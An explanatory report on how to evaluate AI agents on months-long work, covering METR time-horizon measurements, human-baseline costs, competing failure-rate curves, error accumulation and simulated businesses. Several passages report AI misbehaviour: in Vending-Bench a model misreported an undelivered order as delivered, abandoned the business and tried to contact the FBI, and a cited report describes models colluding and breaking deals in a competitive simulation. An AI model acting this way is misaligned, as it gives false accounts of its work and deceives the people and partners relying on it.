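By early 2026, some people at METR doubted that the organisation could keep up with improving agents. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member pointed out that agents had already done some very well-specified software projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months. The writer thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and expected colleagues to struggle to build software tasks that could measure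 the agents' true time horizon.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite (TH2) adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

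The length of tasks that AI models can finish has continued to grow for tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). In January, METR calculated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so a difference of this size is not evidence that progress has slowed.

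A working week is 40 hours, well beyond the longest task in TH1.1. It is also one twelfth of a three-month task.

The models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. MIT Technology Review reported that the researchers found none of them useful, though press accounts disagree about whether there were a few exceptions. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

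One likely reason is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easier when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, than when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the weaker results and welcomed the more creative tests.

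For evaluating months-long work, the results on judgement may matter more than the 40-hour figure, because months-long projects usually involve choosing what to do next and deciding whether the work so far is good enough. Tasks that require such judgement are hard to measure with the time-horizon method, partly because people have to score them. Also, if a model fails at every length in the suite, no point on the fitted curve corresponds to 50% success, and the evaluator can say only that the horizon is probably below the length of the shortest task.

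### The cost of timing people for three months

To extend the method to months in the same way, an evaluator would have to pay people to do months of work. Consider a modest suite of 20 tasks, each taking three months, with three people attempting each. At 480 working hours per attempt, the total is

20 × 3 × 480 = 28,800 hours

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays its human testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, for a total of $75 to $250 an hour. The 20 tasks would cost $4.32 million at $150 an hour, $2.16 million at the lowest rate and $7.2 million at the highest. These figures exclude the cost of building the tasks, checking the work and computing.

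The cost estimate also assumes that every attempt succeeds. METR discards failed attempts when it calculates a task's length but still has to pay for the hours spent on them. If one attempt in three failed, the evaluator would need about 90 attempts to get 60 successful ones, which could cost about $6.5 million.

Three successful attempts per task do not give a very precise estimate of its length. If individual times typically differed from the average by a factor of two in either direction, the geometric mean of three people's times would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5.

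The human work can cost more than the agents' work. The Bun port would take people an estimated 36 person-months. At $150 an hour, having people repeat it once would cost $864,000, about five times what the agents' work cost at list prices.

The timing also takes months, however much the evaluator spends. At 40 hours a week, each attempt takes 12 weeks, so the timing takes at least 84 days even if all 60 people start at once. That is longer than the median release interval of 73 days in the Claude Opus and GPT-5 series. If the evaluator can find only 20 suitable people and each attempts three tasks in turn, the timing takes 36 weeks. Splitting a task among several people might finish it sooner, but the result would then measure how fast a team works.

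However, evaluators can reuse these human times for every later model until the tasks become too easy. This makes the expense easier to justify for a suite that several organisations will use for years than for a single trial.

Recruiting the testers may be harder than paying them. They have to work without AI for their times to be valid, and METR's second study of software developers ran into trouble because many developers refused to do that even for ordinary tasks of a few hours. Few skilled people are likely to agree to work without AI for twelve weeks.

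### Estimates and records of past projects

The simplest substitute is to ask an expert how long the task would take. METR does this for most of its longest tasks. Estimates are quick and cost very little, but they can be badly wrong. When METR prepared TH1.1, it changed the human times of 26 existing tasks.

If an evaluator overestimates the length of every long task by a factor of two, a model strong enough for those tasks will have a measured horizon about twice as long as it should be. This error equals one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the current rate. Using more tasks averages out errors that differ from task to task, but it does not correct an error that the experts share. Errors in task length distort the estimated growth rate less than the horizon, provided the same error affects every model compared.

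Records of past projects can show what work people did. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes between May 2024 and this year, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

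If that rate held throughout, the full 33-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours of work, or 35 person-months. An evaluator could therefore roughly estimate the working time of a very long project without hiring anyone to repeat it. But METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. The contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that did not work, and a list of successful improvements leaves those out. It is reassuring that the two methods agree, but people and a language model may both underestimate time that nobody wrote down. The average may also be too low for recent steps if contributors found the easier gains first.

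METR used these figures to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a highly optimised version of the speedrun. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

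This approach gives partial credit, which suits long work better than a single pass-or-fail result at the end. It still depends on an estimate of human cost, and it requires a project whose quality can be measured by a single number, such as the training time of a language model. No single number measures the success of a new product or a year of management.

### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

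The best-known general criticism of the method is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about how soon AI could replace large numbers of workers. Witkin objects to the tasks and to the people who set their length.

Much of his evidence about the tasks comes from METR's own paper, which acknowledges that every task is scored automatically, leaving less room for open-ended work and value judgements. No task involves other autonomous agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a mistake severely. METR also rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8.

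METR therefore largely accepts the criticism, and the open-ended tasks in its November update partly answer it. The poor results on those tasks support Witkin's view that the original horizons do not apply to all kinds of work. But a company that wants an agent to do well-specified programming with good tests can still learn a lot from the original horizons.

Witkin also calls METR's human testers a very small and biased sample drawn from its researchers' peers. It is hard to say which way such a bias would push the results. Unusually able testers finish sooner, which makes the tasks look shorter and understates the models' horizons. METR's bonus for the fastest tester has a similar effect, and METR says this pushes its estimates towards a lower bound on human time.

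Testers who are new to a problem, by contrast, make tasks look longer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task METR counts as a full working week might therefore take the company's own specialist half a day. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the choice of tester could matter as much as a year of progress. Naam sees an even larger gap between METR's horizons and work inside AI companies, where OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for agents on research tasks of two to four hours.

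An evaluator can deal with much of this by timing the people the agent would work alongside or replace. A firm deciding whether an agent could maintain its accounting software should time its own engineers, because an outside engineer's hours would include weeks spent learning the code.

### Human time and difficulty for a model

Even with accurate times and realistic tasks, the method still assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that all the models share. They also estimated how hard each task was for the models from the pattern of passes and failures.

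Difficulty for models rose roughly in a straight line with task length over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian's shared curve predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data better than the straight line did, on every measure they used. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the curve gave several of them substantially different horizon estimates. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

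The flat range could still affect what people conclude from 80% horizons, because where success changes little with task length, a small change in a model's success rate can move its 80% horizon by many minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes fell inside this range. The Decoder noted that it was about the same as the horizons of older models, but the similarity may be weak evidence about whether the newer model had become more dependable.

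Their reanalysis also shows that repeated runs provide less information than their number suggests. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so a model that repeats a task will probably get the same result again. Evaluators who want a more precise horizon should therefore usually add new tasks before adding more runs of the old ones.

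Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. A further reanalysis in November 2026 changed doubling times by less than 10%, but it shifted individual horizons by a factor of up to 2.3. Evaluators can therefore trust a doubling time from METR's data more than any one model's horizon. The doubling time is enough to calculate the ageing factor, but deciding whether to give a model a 40-hour job depends on its horizon. If an estimated horizon of 40 hours is too high by a factor of 2.3, the true figure could be about 17 hours.

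Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A small rise in a score could mean a huge practical change or almost none, and even a low success rate at something like making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative. If he is right, a doubling of the time horizon has no fixed meaning, and the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes is one example.

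Even if Lewis is right, human time is a practical measure because people already plan and pay for work by the hour. But it predicts a model's success better in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between task length and success on tasks that involve understanding video, and that later researchers found the same across a broad range of paid work. The relationship in METR's software tasks also may not hold beyond 30 hours. The curve could flatten again, so that a model able to do a week of work could also do a month of it, or it could steepen where projects begin to depend on memory and changing goals.

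## Predicting months of work from shorter tests

The longest tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take a person about 30 hours, and a three-month project takes about 500. To predict how an agent would do on the project, an evaluator has to assume how its chance of success falls between 30 and 500 hours. Two assumptions that fit the short tasks about equally well can give predictions for the project that differ by a factor of several hundred.

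### A constant chance of failure

The simplest assumption is that an agent is as likely to fail in one hour of a task, counted in human working time, as in any other. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this roughly fits METR's early results. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, calls h the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

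The formula would hold exactly if a task were a chain of steps, each with an independent risk of failure, and the agent never recovered from a failed step. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents in early 2025 were bad at recovering from mistakes. But he did not formally compare the formula with METR's logistic curve, and he warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

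The formula implies that 80% horizons should be about a third as long as 50% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Agents failed more short tasks than they would under a constant risk. A logistic curve can match this because it has a second parameter, which sets its steepness.

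### From 40 hours to 500

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and a company wants to give it a 500-hour task.

With a constant risk, 500 hours is 12.5 half-lives. The chance of success is 2^(−12.5), which is about 0.02%, or one in 5,800.

On the logistic curve, the 80% horizon determines the steepness: β = 1.39 / log₂(40/8), or about 0.60. The task is log₂(500/40) = 3.64 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so

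ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.60 × 3.64 = −2.18

and p is about 10%.

The estimates are so far apart because the constant-failure curve halves the chance of success every 40 hours, while the logistic curve cuts the odds by about 45% each time the task doubles in length. Going from 40 to 500 hours takes fewer than four doublings, but 500 hours contains more than twelve 40-hour stretches. For a 1,000-hour task, the logistic estimate would fall only to about 6%, and the constant-failure estimate to about one in 34 million. If the logistic curve is read as the history of a single run, it implies that the risk of failure drops to about 0.15% per hour by hour 500, compared with 1.7% per hour throughout under the constant-failure curve.

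In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. It adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. An AI model with a 40-hour horizon and k = 0.6 would have about a 4% chance of success on the 500-hour task, compared with 17% for a person with the same horizon.

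If we instead choose k so that the Weibull curve has the same 80% horizon as the logistic curve, it comes to 0.70:

| Task length | Constant failure | Weibull (k = 0.70) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 500 hours | 0.02% | 1.6% | 10% |

The last two curves agree exactly at both horizons but differ by a factor of six at 500 hours. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, but the data don't determine which curve to use for very short or very long tasks.

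The logistic estimate also depends heavily on the 80% horizon. If that horizon were 5 hours instead of 8, the estimated success rate on 500-hour tasks would be 16%, and at 12 hours it would be 5%. One of the main contributors to METR's original paper warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement. Two parameters have to describe the whole curve, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian confirm an earlier METR finding that curves with one steepness shared by all models predict new results better than curves with a separate steepness for each. An evaluator should therefore estimate the steepness from many models.

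The most direct way to choose between the curves is to test an agent on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon. Given thirty different 160-hour tasks, the agent would complete about two if the constant-failure curve is right, five if the Weibull curve is right and seven if the logistic curve is right. Thirty tasks would probably be enough to reject constant failure, but not to distinguish between the other two.

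More data would not remove every difficulty. The METR author calls speculation about months-long horizons "fraught", partly because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. None of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so we cannot tell from the horizon which is right.

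### Forgiving and unforgiving tasks

Even a perfectly measured curve can mislead someone with a particular job in mind. Suppose half of all tasks are unforgiving, with a half-life of 10 hours for the agent, and the other half are forgiving, with a half-life of 400 hours. The average success rate is 50% at 40 hours and still 21% at 500 hours, so the hourly risk of failure seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. But the agent's chance of succeeding at a 500-hour job is 42% if the job is forgiving and practically zero if it is unforgiving.

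Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length, however precise, can rule out a risk of failure that rises during each task.

Running the same task more than once gives some of the missing information. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a 40-hour task will both succeed as often as one run of an 80-hour task, which is 44% of the time in the example above. If the risk rises during a task, the 80-hour run will succeed less often.

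Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public data and found no clear evidence that the risk falls for any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, results for all five of the strongest models suggested that the risk rises. In the newer release, this evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The method assumes that repeated runs are independent, that short and long tasks have the same mixture of difficulty, and that a long task begins like a short one. METR's data is not enough to confirm any of these assumptions, so the result is better evidence against relying on a falling risk than it is evidence that the risk rises.

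An experiment that varied the length of a single task would be more informative. For example, an evaluator could prepare a software project with natural stopping points after 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours of human work, and run the agent several times to each point.

### When the horizon might reach 500 hours

Evaluators can also forecast when agents will have a 50% horizon of 500 hours. Reaching 500 hours from 40 takes 3.64 doublings. That would take about 13 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 25 months at the 7-month doubling time in METR's original paper.

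A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses. The 80% horizon would have to double almost six times to grow from 8 hours to 500, which would take about 21 months at the faster rate and 42 at the slower one.

The shape of the curve affects forecasts of dates much less than it affects estimates for today's agent. At the faster rate, agents would reach a 90% chance of completing the 500-hour task after about 23 months on the constant-failure curve and 26 months on the logistic curve, assuming the steepness stays the same. The two curves' estimates of today's chance of success differ by a factor of almost 600, but their dates differ by only about three months because exponential growth makes up a large gap in a few doublings.

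An error in the starting horizon matters more. If the true figure is 2.3 times lower, which is within the range of METR's recent revisions, the date is about four months later at the faster growth rate and eight months later at the slower one. The growth rate could also change. The METR author cites a forecast from the AI Futures timelines model in which the date of the first automated coder ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on one assumption about how quickly successive doublings get easier. Agents may also reach a given horizon on test tasks long before they perform as well in a workplace.

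### A hundred agents for four weeks

Some months-long jobs consist mostly of keeping something going. Suppose a company wants an agent to run a small online shop for 13 weeks, and wants 95% confidence that the agent has at least a 90% chance of finishing without a serious failure. The obvious test is to run 29 agents for 13 weeks each and require all of them to succeed, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the true chance were below 90%. The test uses 377 agent-weeks and takes a quarter of a year.

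If the risk is the same in every week of run time, the evaluator can use many short runs instead. Let λ be the failure rate per week. A 90% chance over 13 weeks means that e^(−13λ) = 0.9, so λ is 0.0081, or about one failure every 123 weeks. The chance of no failures in T agent-weeks is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when

T = ln(20) / 0.0081 ≈ 370 agent-weeks

A hundred agents can complete this in 3.7 weeks. The agents' combined running time is about the same as in the obvious test, so the assumption saves calendar time but very little computing. Engineers use the same calculation in reliability tests of hardware and software, where they try to reproduce the mix of conditions in which the product will be used.

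An agent with a true success rate of 95% over 13 weeks has only a 23% chance of passing the test, which requires 370 agent-weeks without a failure. An evaluator who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 585 agent-weeks for the same confidence.

The calculation fails if problems build up during a run. Suppose an agent's notes outgrow the model's context window in week six. Every 13-week run would fail, even though all the four-week runs would succeed. A gradual increase in risk also makes the test less informative. If the risk grows in proportion to the time already worked (k = 2 in the Weibull formula), the hundred agents need to run for about seven weeks instead of 3.7. Four-week runs in September will also miss the Christmas rush and the end-of-year accounts.

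Copies of an agent can also fail together because they share weights and a harness. Suppose the hundred agents work in ten simulated shops, and the ten agents in each shop always succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has only 37 independent agent-weeks. With no failures, these support a success rate of about 35% over 13 weeks, rather than 90%.

In METR's data, repeated runs of one task usually have the same result. A parallel test therefore gains more from varying the shops, suppliers, products and starting dates than from repeating the same run. Zhao also looked for extra agreement between runs that METR had started at about the same time, since these might share a software fault, and found no clear sign of it. But the check was weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

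### Whether errors build up or get corrected

An evaluator can use tasks that take a day or two to check whether results on short tests predict results on longer ones. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing a long task into stages that each have a clear test of success. The agent attempts each stage from a checkpoint where the earlier stages have been completed correctly. The evaluator multiplies the stages' success rates to predict the success rate for the whole task, then compares this prediction with the results of complete runs.

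For instance, an agent that succeeds on each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the long run is causing additional failures. Peng and colleagues call the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual rate the horizon residual, which here is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual near zero means that results on the short stages predict the long task well. A negative residual means that the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it goes back and repairs its mistakes.

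Peng and colleagues also collect evidence that agents have trouble building on their own work. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs arranged in 100 sequences, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or higher on separate stages of software projects, but the best score on continuous work was 38%. Peng and colleagues point out that the SWE-Milestone comparison is not yet a residual, because nobody has multiplied the separate results to predict the continuous score.

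Mittal (2026) studied the same problem in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, using artificial tasks in which the experimenter could set the exact number of steps. The study tested nine models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by roughly the same proportion with each additional step, as expected if the failure rate per step were constant. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Early mistakes that made later answers wrong could explain part of that drop.

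One of Mittal's tasks, in which an agent follows a hidden chain of links, shows that short tests can badly mispredict performance on longer ones. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links and 87% of the time with eight. If sixteen links were equivalent to two independent runs of eight, it would have succeeded 76% of the time, but the actual rate was 13%. The models tested were old or small by late 2026 standards, so these rates should not be applied to current agents. Even with better models, it is still risky to extrapolate from task lengths at which the success rate has barely fallen.

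Mittal also found that success fell faster when the harness gave the model only a shortened history of its work. In a months-long run, the full history will eventually become too long for the model and the harness will have to shorten it, but a short test may end before that happens.

Agents can sometimes correct their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. The model made errors in 79% of runs on one and 96% on the other. It recovered from about 19% of the faulty steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. More capable models may do much better. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs for their original paper and found that newer models adapted to mistakes far more often than an early GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

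The harness can also help an agent recover from mistakes. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a harness that saves matching checkpoints of the model's context and the working environment. After a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier checkpoint and try again with information about what went wrong. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks with several models and harnesses. An evaluator should therefore measure the residual with the same harness that the long job will use, including its checkpoints. Restoring a checkpoint can't undo some mistakes, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

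### Agents that improve during a run

In some kinds of work, more time helps. An agent trying to speed up a program, for example, can test an idea, discard it if it fails, and keep the best version so far. In July 2026, a research team at ByteDance published *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a large study of how agents' scores improve in such work. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. By the recorded estimates, a task would take a human expert 57 hours on average and 320 hours at most.

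The researchers ran five models three times on each task, for 12 hours each time, and extra experiments brought the total to about 38,000 hours. Agents could run their own tests without limit. They could also submit work to a separate scoring program, which returned feedback without revealing its test cases.

Individual runs were uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one run, which reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, the agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. That was enough to raise the score from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Averaged over all the tasks, progress followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which the researchers call a log-sigmoid law:

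score(t) = M / (1 + (t₀/t)^b)

M is the level at which the score flattens out, t₀ is the time the score takes to reach half of M, and b is the steepness. Here t is the agent's run time, not human working time. The formula has the same shape as METR's logistic curve, except that it rises with time and describes an average score instead of a chance of success.

Over 12 hours, the curve explains at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score. It fits almost as well in runs of 28 hours (80 tasks, four models) and 72 hours (18 tasks, two models). Fitting a finished run is much easier than forecasting one, so the researchers also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest of the 12-hour run. The typical error was less than one point for every model.

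That forecast extended the data by a factor of less than two, but a 13-week run is about 30 times as long as the study's longest runs. A curve through Claude Opus 4.8's average scores at 2, 6 and 12 hours flattens out at about 55, four points above its 12-hour score, so extending it to 13 weeks would predict almost no further progress. That could be right for these tasks, but the researchers describe M as the attainable score over the period they fitted, not an absolute limit. They also expect the law to fail where a task has severe bottlenecks, and a project that waits for customers or suppliers has them.

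Each score is also the best the agent has achieved so far, so scores can never go down. This is reasonable for optimising a program, where the agent can keep its best version. But it would hide most of what matters in running a shop, where a bad month can wipe out the profits of a good one.

Another of the study's experiments, which bears on the use of parallel runs, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The model scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours. When the researchers divided the same time into six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best result, it scored 36.1. The short attempts did not benefit from accumulated experience, so a set of short tests can underestimate a long run as well as overestimate it.

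### The test for a short measure

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial may need years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) notes that surrogates make trials cheaper but may only be correlated with the real outcome. Even when the two are strongly associated, a treatment can improve the surrogate and make the real outcome worse, which *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) calls the surrogate paradox. Similarly, an agent could finish eight-hour tasks faster by writing code that is very hard to change three months later.

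*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical research to companies that test changes to AI products. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a quick offline test can replace an experiment with real users. He shows that a short measure can explain outcomes perfectly within each experiment and still fail to predict which changes will help. The reverse can also happen. A company therefore needs a collection of past changes for which it has both the short result and the real outcome.

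For months-long work, each past case is an agent with a given model and harness. The short measure has to predict how the long-run result changes when a new model replaces an old one. It is not enough that, for a single model, runs that start well also tend to finish well, which is roughly what the 6.5-hour forecasts in *EdgeBench* show.

To test whether a short measure predicts long-run results, an evaluator first finalizes the measure, the scoring rules and the prediction formula using only older models. The evaluator then predicts the long-run results of models not used in that step, ideally including some from other developers, before anyone sees those results. The measure passes if its errors are too small to change the decision it will inform. If the company needs 90% reliability, a measure that is typically off by 20 percentage points is no use, even if it correlates strongly with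 long-run success.

Scores on most AI benchmarks improve with each generation of models, so almost any short test will correlate with long-run results across models from several years. A good test must also predict those results better than the release date alone. A stricter check is whether it can predict the better of two models released at about the same time. Guessing would get five out of five independent pairs right about 3% of the time, and four out of four about 6% of the time, so a perfect record on only four pairs is weak evidence.

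Noise can also make a useful short measure look like a weak predictor. If an agent's true success rate is 60%, an estimate from five long runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points. In one of Schultzberg's worked examples, the short measure accounts for 60% of the variation in outcomes, but noise in both the measure and the outcomes makes it appear to account for only 24%. He corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error. The correction requires many past cases (his example has 200), and no evaluator has months-long results for 200 models.

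A plausible measure may fail even with plenty of data. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy. The quick measure was weakly related to readers' behaviour, although both were measured precisely. Under his decision rule, all 183 changes went to a test with real users. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be over long tasks.

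A short test that predicts long-run results can later stop doing so, for example because developers begin to train their models on similar short tasks. Evaluators will not notice this if they give long tests only to agents whose short results are unclear, because they will have no long-run results for the agents that passed easily. Schultzberg proposes also giving the long test to a random sample of the agents that clearly passed and, if necessary, of those that clearly failed.

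## Simulating long periods in less time

A short test can miss problems that take weeks to develop, such as notes that outgrow the model's context window. An evaluator can simulate those weeks without most of the waiting by putting the agent in an artificial world with a fast clock. In the formula run time = W/s + D, this removes most of D, the time spent waiting for outside events, and leaves W/s, the agent's own working time. If an agent needs half an hour per simulated day to look after a shop, a 90-day simulation can finish in 45 hours.

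### How to build a simulation

A simulated clock is a time that the test software stores and can change. The software keeps a list of future events in date order, such as a delivery on day 12 or a price rise at 14:05 on day 13. When the agent waits, the software moves the clock to the agent's next waking time, applies every event scheduled before then, and shows the agent the result, so a three-week wait can take less than a second.

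Building such a test takes six steps:

1. Choose a source of events. Designers can write a script, generate events with formulas or a language model, or replay records of things that really happened.
2. Choose what moves the clock. Each action can cost a fixed amount of time, or time can pass only when the agent waits. Some tests have no clock, and finishing one task brings the next.
3. Hide the future, so that the agent cannot look up anything dated after the simulated present.
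4. Choose how the agent can wake up: after a set time, on a schedule, or when something changes.
5. Choose a score. It can be a single result at the end, such as a bank balance, or the share of deadlines the agent met along the way.
6. Find out how well a skilled person does, and what an agent would score by doing nothing. Then run each agent several times.

### A simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what it has sold. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula calculates sales from each product's price,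 the day of the week, the season, the weather and the range of goods, then adds random noise.

Most runs took five to ten real hours, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. The human baseline was one person, who worked for five hours, covered 67 days and finished with $844. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an undelivered order as delivered, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a larger window might not have prevented them.

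These models are now old, and Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has replaced it with a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, but this is not a measured baseline. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a variant where several models compete.

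Newer models do not always do better. In a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. His team first suspected a fault in the benchmark. He attributes Opus 4.8's lower score to Anthropic's removal of some business training. If he is right, a customer who relied on general capability scores would have expected the wrong model to win.

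Researchers have since simulated other businesses, including a supermarket and groups of online shops. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers several of these, points out that evaluators can learn little from a final balance about why an agent succeeded or failed. To find out, they also have to record problems such as empty shelves, late orders and unpaid refunds.

### Replaying real news and markets

A designer can replay real events in the order they happened instead of inventing them. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 and asked agents to forecast 330 events. Each simulated day, an agent could search the articles published so far, see which questions had been settled and revise its other forecasts before moving the clock to the next day.

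To keep agents from seeing information from after the simulated date, the researchers built their own collection of 7.36 million articles, because they found that the date filters of commercial search services let later information through. They also blocked web access and prevented agents from opening files outside their own workspace and the permitted articles.

GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was right for 24.8% of questions. That rose to 31.2% when it received each question separately, one day before the answer became known. The same news was available in both cases, so managing all the questions over three months lowered its score by 6.4 percentage points. In another experiment, every model began with the weakest model's forecasts. None improved them enough to match the score for making no forecasts, even though the agents could see that their results were poor.

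*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used replay to study how an agent decides when to act. Its eight tasks cover periods of two weeks to two months and use recorded news, market prices, company filings and social-media posts. It tested eight models with three ways of waking up. An agent could sleep for a time it chose, write a small program to watch for changes, or follow a basic schedule that it could add its own appointments to.

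These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Task | Sleeping | Watching program | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of sudden price moves | 11.2 ± 0.7 | 15.5 ± 0.8 | 14.7 ± 1.2 |
| Forecast events | 15.0 ± 8.2 | 31.7 ± 12.2 | 7.0 ± 24.1 |
| Record company filings | 10.0 ± 10.3 | 76.2 ± 13.7 | 61.4 ± 23.1 |
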